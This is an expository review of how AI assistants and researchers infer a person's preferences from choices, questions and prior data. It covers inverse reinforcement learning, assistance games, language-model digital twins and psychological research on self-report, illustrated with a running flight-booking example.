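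People underused this method too. When given the choice before each prediction, they chose to see the picture only about 48% of the time. In the last experiment, people made the same mistake when trying to work out how they themselves had felt about some pictures a month earlier. They expected to do better by watching videos of their own faces, but did better by looking at the pictures again.

These experiments compared sharing a situation with reading a face, and no group could ask the other person how they felt. The pictures also varied so widely that much of the difference in ratings probably came from the pictures rather than the viewers. Sharing the situation should help less when tastes differ. For example, two travellers can sit through the same long stop in Madrid and disagree about whether saving €150 was worth it.

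## What can be inferred from a person's choices alone?

In the Lisbon example, the assistant estimated from past bookings that there was a 70% chance that price matters more to the user. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making such estimates. These methods use a person's observed behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Researchers have proved that some different preferences lead to exactly the same choices, so even unlimited observation of those choices cannot distinguish them.

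### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that scores highly under it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function that someone's recorded behaviour maximizes. They thought this might help machines learn skills from experts, and help scientists work out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimizing.

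Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible under the true reward function. They described all the reward functions that fit this assumption and found a great many, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among them, they suggested the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is only a rule of thumb, since a person's real preferences may not have that property.

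Perfect behaviour is also too much to expect of people. If a traveller who always buys the cheapest ticket once clicks on a dearer one by mistake, a reward function based only on price no longer fits the record. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, instead calculated how probable each reward function is, given prior knowledge and the person's actions. Their method allows for mistakes by assuming that better options are more likely choices:

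P(choice | preference) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The left side is the probability that someone with a given preference makes a given choice. Utility is the number that the preference assigns to the option, and "exp" means raising e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to one. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers call this chooser noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

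### The Lisbon flights, worked through

Suppose the user books the cheap one-stop flight. If price matters more to them, the cheap flight has a utility of 2 and the direct flight has a utility of 1. If time matters more, the reverse is true. Let β be 1, and suppose the assistant starts with no information about which matters more, so it gives each preference a probability of 50%.

A user who cares more about price picks the cheap flight with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. A user who cares more about time picks it with probability 27%. The two preferences started out equally likely, so by Bayes' rule, one cheap booking raises the assistant's probability that price matters more from 50% to 73%. A second cheap booking raises it to 0.73² ÷ (0.73² + 0.27²), or 88%, and a third raises it to 95%.

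These numbers depend heavily on β. A single booking would have brought the assistant to 95% with β = 3, but only to 52% with β = 0.1. The calculation also assumes that the preference doesn't change and that each booking is separate evidence of it, but two tickets bought in the same week on the same tight budget should count for less.

### Different preferences, same bookings

After ten cheap bookings in a row, the probability that price matters more is above 99.99%. But the assistant has compared that explanation with only one alternative, and others explain the bookings as well or better.

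| Explanation | Chance of booking the €90 flight each time | Flight that would suit the user if they were free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Price matters, and the user tends to pick the better option (β = 1) | 73% | One-stop |
| Time matters, but the user tends to pick the worse option (β = −1) | 73% | Direct |
| Nothing matters, and every outcome scores zero | 50% | Either |
| Time matters, but the user's employer won't pay more than €150 | 100% | Direct |

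A reward function that gives every outcome zero makes all behaviour optimal, because no alternative scores higher. It therefore always solves the problem as Ng and Russell posed it. The noisily rational model handles this case fairly well because it predicts that a user who cares about nothing would choose as if by tossing a coin. Ten cheap bookings in a row are then about 45 times more likely from a user who cares about price.

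The user with β = −1 is harder to rule out. This person values time, so the cheap flight has a utility of 1 and the direct flight 2, but the negative β makes them more likely to choose the worse option. Their chance of picking the cheap flight is e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 73% again. The two explanations give the same probability for every possible choice, so even a thousand bookings would not favour either.

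Such a user sounds absurd, and an assistant can exclude them by assuming that β is positive. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot justify this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If both the reward function and the planner are reversed, the behaviour stays the same.

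Scientists often choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce each combination of planner and reward function, and found that preferring simpler combinations did not help. Reversing a sensible combination adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the absurd version is about as simple as the original. One of the simplest explanations is that the person values doing whatever they did.

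They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person is far more complicated than these accounts. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake. Developers would have to build similar assumptions into an assistant.

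An assistant that books flights can fairly safely assume that users don't prefer the flights they avoid. Systematic mistakes are a more realistic worry. If a booking site lists the cheapest fare first and the user tends to click the top result, their choices will overstate how much they care about price. Random mistakes would cancel out over many bookings, but this bias makes the assistant more and more certain of the wrong answer.

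The employer's limit is the most ordinary explanation in the table. If every booking was for work and the company pays no more than €150, the user could never have taken the €240 flight. An assistant that doesn't know about the limit treats the ten bookings as free choices, so it picks the nine-hour journey when the user plans a holiday. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied algorithms that are wrong about which options a person had, and found that the consequences can be catastrophic.

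Beliefs cause the same difficulty. A user may prefer direct flights but book a connecting one because they think this airline often cancels its direct flights. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from reward functions to world models, which also include an agent's beliefs about how its environment works. It examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation when its past behaviour fits several world models.

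### How far wrong the estimate can be

It might not matter that several reward functions fit a person's choices, as long as they all recommend the same actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out when this is true for the standard models of how people choose, including perfect and noisy rationality. If the model is correct, the ambiguity is harmless when the assistant uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it observed the person, but this is not guaranteed in a new environment. Observing someone in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, so the assistant might learn more from a single holiday booking than from ten more work trips. The holiday booking would not reveal that a user has β = −1, however, because that user would choose perversely on holiday too.

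However, the model of the chooser is never exactly correct. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate studied how much such errors matter. Some are harmless. For example, if the assistant assumes the wrong positive value of β, it can still recover the right ranking of the ways a person might behave, because a higher β has the same effect as larger utilities.

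Errors about how people value the future can do much more damage. Most people care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it, so an algorithm has to assume a discount rate. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed rate is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the real one.

For example, suppose the algorithm assumes that a reward one step later counts for 89% of its value. It can then add 890 points to the reward function for arriving in Madrid and subtract 1,000 for leaving at the next step. Under that assumption the two changes cancel out, because 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so the altered reward function fits the user's behaviour just as well. But if a later reward actually counts for 90% to this user, the changes add up to 890 − 900 = −10. The user now appears to dislike Madrid ten times as strongly as they prefer one flight to the other,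 though nothing they did suggests it.

The same holds for small errors about how actions lead to outcomes, such as the chance of missing a connection. These worst-case results show that the standard models cannot guarantee a good estimate, not that the estimate will usually be bad. An algorithm that considered only plausible reward functions would never add 890 points for Madrid, although it might exclude the true reward function. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the chooser caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

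*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't choose as the model assumes, the reward function it implies is still well defined. That function may not be the person's own, and the output may give no sign that the model is wrong.

People may also still be finding out what they like. A new traveller's first few bookings, for example, may be experiments. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated an assistant trying to help people who were learning the payoffs of different options by repeatedly choosing among them. An assistant that modelled this learning improved the results of most of the simulated learners. One that assumed they already knew what they wanted and made only random errors could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

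### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the person as acting alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is a poor way to learn how to help someone. A person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches shows it very little. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and pointed out where the spare coffee is, while the robot asked about the button with the steam symbol and tried making coffee itself.

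They proposed a model now called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and pursue the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and tries to earn as much reward as it can under the true one. It learns the person's wishes without adopting them, so it can learn that the person wants coffee without wanting any itself.

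In an example from the paper, a person wants paperclips, staples or some of each, but can make only two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If they were acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then infer that they mainly want staples and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by acting in a way that teaches the robot what they want, even if they lose a little at first.

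Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in simulations of a robot that learned from a demonstration which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 random reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than ones that collected the most reward. The robot did best when it modelled the demonstrator as moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it modelled the behaviour as random, and if it assumed perfection, too many reward functions would have led to the same route.

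In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about the person's reward function, which gives it reason to watch, ask and defer. Watching helps because the person's actions are evidence about the reward function. Asking makes sense when an answer could improve what the machine does enough to justify the trouble. Deferring makes sense because a user who cancels a booking has shown that the booking probably scored badly on that function. A machine that is confident and wrong may have no reason to do any of these.

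*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person's choices can't correct a robot's wrong guess about what they want. The person and the robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, a block on top fits only an L-shape, while a block at the side fits both shapes. Someone who wants the other shape must place the block at the side. Someone who wants the L can do either, so the robot expects them to choose the side half the time. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the other shape. If the robot starts out 20% sure of that shape, it ends up 33% sure, however rational it believes the person to be. It then builds the L, and no move by the person could have prevented this.

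Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. It disappears if the robot assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it. A person who wanted the L would then have placed the block on top, because that move fits only the L. If the person places the block at the side instead, the robot can infer that they want the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for a limited class of games in which each goal can have its own identifying action.

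But some people don't choose their moves as signals. A person who wants the L and puts a block at the side without thinking will now get the wrong shape. For this reason, other researchers have questioned whether robots should read actions this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that doing so gives people more control over the result, whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate.

An alternative to an assistance game is to learn the reward function first and then act on it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues that it is better to learn and act at the same time. A machine that does so can ask only about what affects its next steps, start on work that would be useful under any plausible preference, and postpone a question until the person can answer it. For example, an assistant planning a trip could check the calendar and find the available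 flights before asking anything. If only one flight arrives in time for the user's meeting, the assistant doesn't need to ask about price and travel time. An assistant that had to learn the user's preferences first would have asked about both anyway, along with seats and meals.

### A helper for building houses

Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan for everything it might learn later. Until recently, researchers had studied only small ones, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant can move, place blocks and break them, but it can't ask questions.

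A standard reinforcement learning method failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next, and the program uses these estimates to compare possible actions several steps ahead.

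With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3% and saved the player about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

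Laidlaw and colleagues also tested which model of the player works best. One model was a program trained to maximize reward with some randomness, which approximates the noisily rational chooser that is convenient for calculations like the Lisbon one. It predicted real players' actions badly and was far too efficient, finishing 96% of a house in five minutes when real people finished 42%. Programs that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. Adding some planning to the imitation brought the share finished to 44%, and models of this kind generally produced the best assistants.

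*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the same person and assistant interact repeatedly and the assistant sees only the person's actions.

### What a question adds

An assistant that only watches can learn only from the choices that come up. While the employer's limit applies, users who value price and users who value time both book the €90 flight every time, so the assistant can't tell which kind of user it has by watching more work trips. An assistant that asks can describe a choice the user has never faced: "If you were paying yourself and could take either flight, which would you book?" It can also ask directly what explains the bookings, for instance whether the company limits fares.

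The answer is still evidence that the assistant has to interpret. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to value time or price more, and the user says they would choose the direct flight. If nine in ten users who value time would say this, but only one in ten who value price would, the probability that time matters more rises to 90%. But people can be less careful about price when they aren't actually paying. If four in ten users who value price would also choose the direct flight when asked, the same answer raises the probability to only 69%.

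These proportions are a model of the speaker, just as β is part of a model of the chooser, and the assistant can get either wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to speech, because answering a question is behaviour. A user who perversely books the flight they like less might also name that flight when asked, and the assistant can rule this out only by assuming that people usually try to answer truthfully. That assumption is reasonable for most questions about flights, although people's answers sometimes conflict with what they do.

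Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also model conversation as an assistance game. Their assistant uses a language model to propose and score the user's possible intents, and simulates how the user would answer a question it might ask. They tested it with a separate simulated user and deliberately gave the assistant a model that didn't match how that user responded, since no assistant has an exact model of a real person.

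## How well can language models predict one particular person's preferences?

A language model can predict a person's preferences from their choices, from what they have said in past conversations, surveys or interviews, and from what it learned in training about similar people. Given hours of a person's answers on related subjects, a recent model predicted their survey answers clearly better than always picking the most common answer would. But when the questions moved to new subjects, the models in the largest comparison could barely distinguish one person from another.

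### How information about a person reaches the model

The simplest way to have a language model predict one particular person's answers is to put an interview with that person, or a list of their survey answers, in the prompt (the text the model receives before it replies) and instruct the model to respond as they would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin a person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. A summary a tenth as long worked about as well.

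An assistant that talks with someone for months may instead keep notes in memory, such as "prefers direct flights". When a new request arrives, a program adds only the notes that look relevant to the prompt, so the model doesn't have access to the rest.

Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. They usually train it on many people's answers, so that it learns which answers tend to go together, and then put one person's details in the prompt.

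### What counts as a good prediction

A program can appear to predict each person's preferences well without using any information about them as individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 travellers prefer the cheap flight to Lisbon. A program that predicts "cheap" for everyone is right 70% of the time. But people aren't fully consistent, so perhaps only 80 of the 100 would give the same answer two weeks later. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this retest figure, because a model can't be expected to predict people's answers more reliably than people repeat them. The program's score then rises to 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%.

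Two tests can show whether a model predicts individual preferences or just gives the typical answer for everyone. The first compares the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common or average answer. The second takes one question at a time and calculates the correlation across people, which shows whether people with higher predictions gave higher answers. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone gets no credit on the second test.

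### Interviews with 1,052 people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and views on society. The first version of the study reported that models given these interviews predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

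A November 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds more comparisons. The researchers withheld each person's answers to the scored questions and removed questions that largely repeated the interview or one another.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched exactly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
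| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a different model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The combined interview and survey score is 92% when divided by the retest figure, but always choosing the most common answer already gets 75%. The improvement over that baseline is more informative. People's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above the baseline. Demographics closed 1.1 points of that gap, and the interview and survey together closed 13.5, or about two thirds.

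The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Randomly removing 80% of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The participants also played five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. The interview and survey did not improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey. It was 0.28 when everyone was predicted to make the average choice, and 0.21 when people's own earlier choices were used as the prediction. So what people said about themselves helped to predict their other statements but not what they did with money. This limits how useful such information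 may be to an assistant that books flights, because it has to predict choices.

### Digital twins on new subjects

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building digital twins of 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.42 hours answering 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Twins built from these answers predicted participants' responses to questions held back for testing with about 72% accuracy. That is 88% of the accuracy achieved by using participants' own earlier answers to predict their answers when asked again.

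Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. The twins answered the same questions. The researchers scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

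| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins hundreds of answers made them no more accurate than giving them 14 demographic facts, to within the margin of error. It did improve the correlation, which can rise even when accuracy doesn't, because a twin can put two people in the right order and still get both ratings wrong. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions shows who feels less in control. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

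Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and found no improvement.

### Right about the group, wrong about the person

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reconciles the two seemingly conflicting sets of results for the same twins by splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Predicting the average for everyone, with no information about the individual, reaches 92.6% of retest accuracy on the paper's reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The average also beat the models in the paper's three other datasets.

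Models can't predict random deviations, but about 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable. Ahn and colleagues measured this using 49 of the 88 Twin-2K-500 questions that were asked twice, about four weeks apart for the typical participant. Only a small part of this stable variation came from some people giving higher answers in general. Most of it was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part.

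The interviews in Park and colleagues' study probably beat the most common answer by ten points partly because the interviews and surveys covered politics, religion and family, which were also the subjects of the scored questions. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within Twin-2K-500. The model's predictions captured 13.4% of the variation in people's deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on the other 29, although people's answers were about equally stable on both sets. Park and colleagues also used a newer model and a different score, so the subject matter may not explain the whole gap.

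A long record of someone's preferences in one area may be little help to an assistant in another. An assistant with years of someone's flight bookings and complaints about airports could be good at choosing their flights but poor at predicting which hotels they would like.

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the personality test answers of 816 people and had the models fill in nine other questionnaires as those people. The models closely reproduced how traits go together across people. That is enough for a company choosing one default setting for all its users, but not for an assistant choosing a ticket for one traveller.

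### Stereotyped guesses

A model that knows only someone's demographics tends to predict what is typical of their group, or its own default answer. Park and colleagues compared simulations based on demographics with a generic simulation that had no personal information. The demographic simulations matched the generic one on 75% of answers but matched the real person on only 61%. When the simulations also used the person's interview and survey, they matched the generic one on 64% of answers and the person on 73%.

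Even with the full survey record, the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study gave answers closer to those of twins given only demographics than to those of the people they represented. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between education groups shrank from 6.9 points with demographics alone to 2.7 with the interview and survey.

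People who differ most from the average are most at risk of being predicted badly. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a personality questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's estimates of openness to experience were off by an average of 0.5 points on a five-point scale, but by only 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and by 1.1 for the least open quarter. The posts often added little, and Gemma, a small model from Google, predicted openness slightly better without them.

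If an assistant knows only that a user is a 20-year-old student, it might book the €90 flight to Lisbon. That flight would suit many students, but not one whose parents are paying and who gets ill on long journeys.

### Preferences from earlier conversations

Assistants more often learn about people from conversation than from a two-hour interview, and preferences mentioned months ago may no longer hold. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle such changes, using 360 simulated users with six months of conversations each. In one example, a user likes philosophical questions in the style of Socrates, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model must later choose the reply that suits her best from five options, and one of the wrong replies fits her old preference.

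The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations, which removed the easy ones. All 25 models picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if they had spread their errors evenly across the wrong answers.

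Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding those conversations was not the main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. A user might have provided the same information if the assistant had asked.

The benchmark may underestimate how well models infer preferences, because its data generator set each user's new preference. A real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic questions. To make the changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Of 470 planned events, such as new experiences, 17.5% came with a large shift in two to five of the six preferences the person had linked to the event. Most events brought no such shift, so an assistant can't assume that every piece of news changes what a user wants.

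A preference can also be current but wrong for the request. Someone who usually wants the cheapest fare, for example, may not want it when flying to a funeral. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. When the models wrote their own replies, they got both situations right in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, they applied the preference both times.

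In one pair of situations, a user with a stored preference for single-origin pour-over coffee wants advice on what to buy at a market stall. In the second situation, the user's wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when it chose from four prepared replies, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

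The models often recognized a suitable reply but failed to write one. Even when a model had chosen correctly in both situations of a pair, it usually applied the preference in both of its own replies. Another language model judged the replies, and Lu and colleagues excluded any that covered both possibilities, such as "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company". The scores therefore describe only replies that committed to one option, although an unsure assistant might reasonably cover both.

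### Does it help to tell a model to imagine the user?

In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, people predicted another person's views more accurately when they asked that person, but not when they imagined the person's perspective. Models' predictions also seem to improve with information about the person, which an instruction to answer as them does not provide. In the data from the 19 new studies, a model given only that instruction accounted for 0.10% of the variation in people's deviations from the average. Adding demographics raised this to 2.19%, and the full survey record raised it to 4.44%. Instructions to reason step by step did not raise it further.

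Instructions can help a model use facts it already has. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, tested models on stories like the puzzle about Vicki's violin, in which a character misses an event. They had the model first list only the events the character knew about, then answer from that list. On one set of questions about false beliefs, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 87.75%. The stories contained everything the model needed to answer. People told to take another's perspective also did better on the violin puzzle, but they didn't get better at predicting real people.

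Unlike a spouse, a model can have 500 of a person's answers word for word in its prompt, and it can also learn from other people's answers to the same question. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula to the survey records and to hundreds of other participants' answers to the question, without using the person's own answer. The formula accounted for 9.0% of the variation in deviations in the new studies, about twice as much as the language model, which had not seen the other participants' answers.

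What a model learns from fine-tuning may not carry over to new questions. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, one fine-tuned model accounted for 7.57% of the variation in the studies it was trained on, but only 0.73% in new ones.

Models and people also tend to make different mistakes. A spouse who guesses wrong is often projecting their own taste. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to the answers the same model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy.

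### Guessing compared with asking

The Twin-2K-500 data can be used to compare inferring an answer with having asked for it. Ahn and colleagues predicted people's answers from those they had given to the same questions about four weeks earlier. The earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific variation, while the language model, which had not seen them, recovered about 10%. As in Eyal and colleagues' experiment with couples, this advantage applies only to questions that someone has asked.

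A model that asks questions may still not make good use of the answers. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested models on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each model saw some of a person's goals and the plan that the person expected, and had to work out the complete list of goals. They compared the model's initial guesses with its conclusions after it asked questions, which another language model answered in the person's place.

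On the blocks puzzles, a version of Gemma found exactly the right goals 13% of the time by guessing and 42% after asking. Its average across all five kinds of puzzle rose from 18% to 24%, while the average for Qwen, an Alibaba model, fell from 29% to 24%. With differently worded instructions, Gemma's average rose from 12% to 27% and Qwen's hardly changed.

Some of the replies to the models' questions were wrong or misleading, which would make asking look less useful than it is, while others simply listed the goals, which would make it look more useful. After asking, the models were also more likely to add goals that the person didn't have. Qwen did this in 11% of its answers when guessing and 36% after asking. A travel assistant making this mistake might learn that the user has a meeting at two, correctly switch to the direct flight, and then book a hotel that the user hadn't mentioned.

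## How much weight should a person's own answer carry?

Most of the experiments described so far scored a guess by comparing it with what the person said, so the person's answer was right by definition. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes ask for things they turn out not to want, so their answers are imperfect evidence of their preferences. But asking is also a way to get permission. A surgeon who has correctly guessed that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the decision belongs to the patient.

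### People know their wishes better than their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

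People also named causes that had no effect. In another study, students rated a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to the ratings, but 55% of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of theirs. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. These explanations are often correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

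The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. For example, some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves making it.

Even if the conclusion is right, it applies mainly to the reasons people give. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. "I'd rather take the direct flight" is therefore better evidence than "I always book the cheap one because of the price", since the person may not realise they also choose that flight because the booking site lists it first. Eyal and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people can be wrong about their mental processes and may shade their answers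 on sensitive subjects, but argue that what people say about their conscious beliefs, emotions and attitudes is still the best predictor of their behaviour. This isn't true of all behaviour, since the interviews in Park and colleagues' study did not improve predictions of how people played games for money.

People can also lose track of what they chose. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. On some trials, the researchers present the rejected face as the chosen one, and participants explain why that face is more attractive. If an assistant says "you told me you preferred the stopover" and the user agrees and gives a reason, the assistant can't be sure the user ever preferred it.

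More recent research gives more support to self-report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. The options differed in nine ways, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

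Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid more for estimating the weights more accurately. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The people who made the choices therefore seemed to know something about their priorities that another person could not easily infer from 100 of their decisions.

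But the conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and the choices involved features that people expect to matter, unlike the position of a stocking. The researchers also measured accuracy by comparing the reports with the choices, so the study shows that people's reports fit their behaviour, but not that either reveals what would satisfy them most.

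### When the question shapes the answer

Sometimes a person has no settled preference to report. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while answering, so two ways of asking the same thing can produce opposite answers.

In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets would win 9 chips on average.

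Participants first chose which of two bets they would rather play, a safer one or a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. A dealer can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, let her swap it for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet back for 8. She ends up with no bet and 4 fewer chips, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

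Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when asked for a price, but give more weight to the chance of winning when asked to choose. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash. In their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people may build preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

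The form of a question can also change people's answers when no gambling is involved. Slovic describes a study of two road safety programmes, one of which would save more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that would save more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they work out an exact trade-off.

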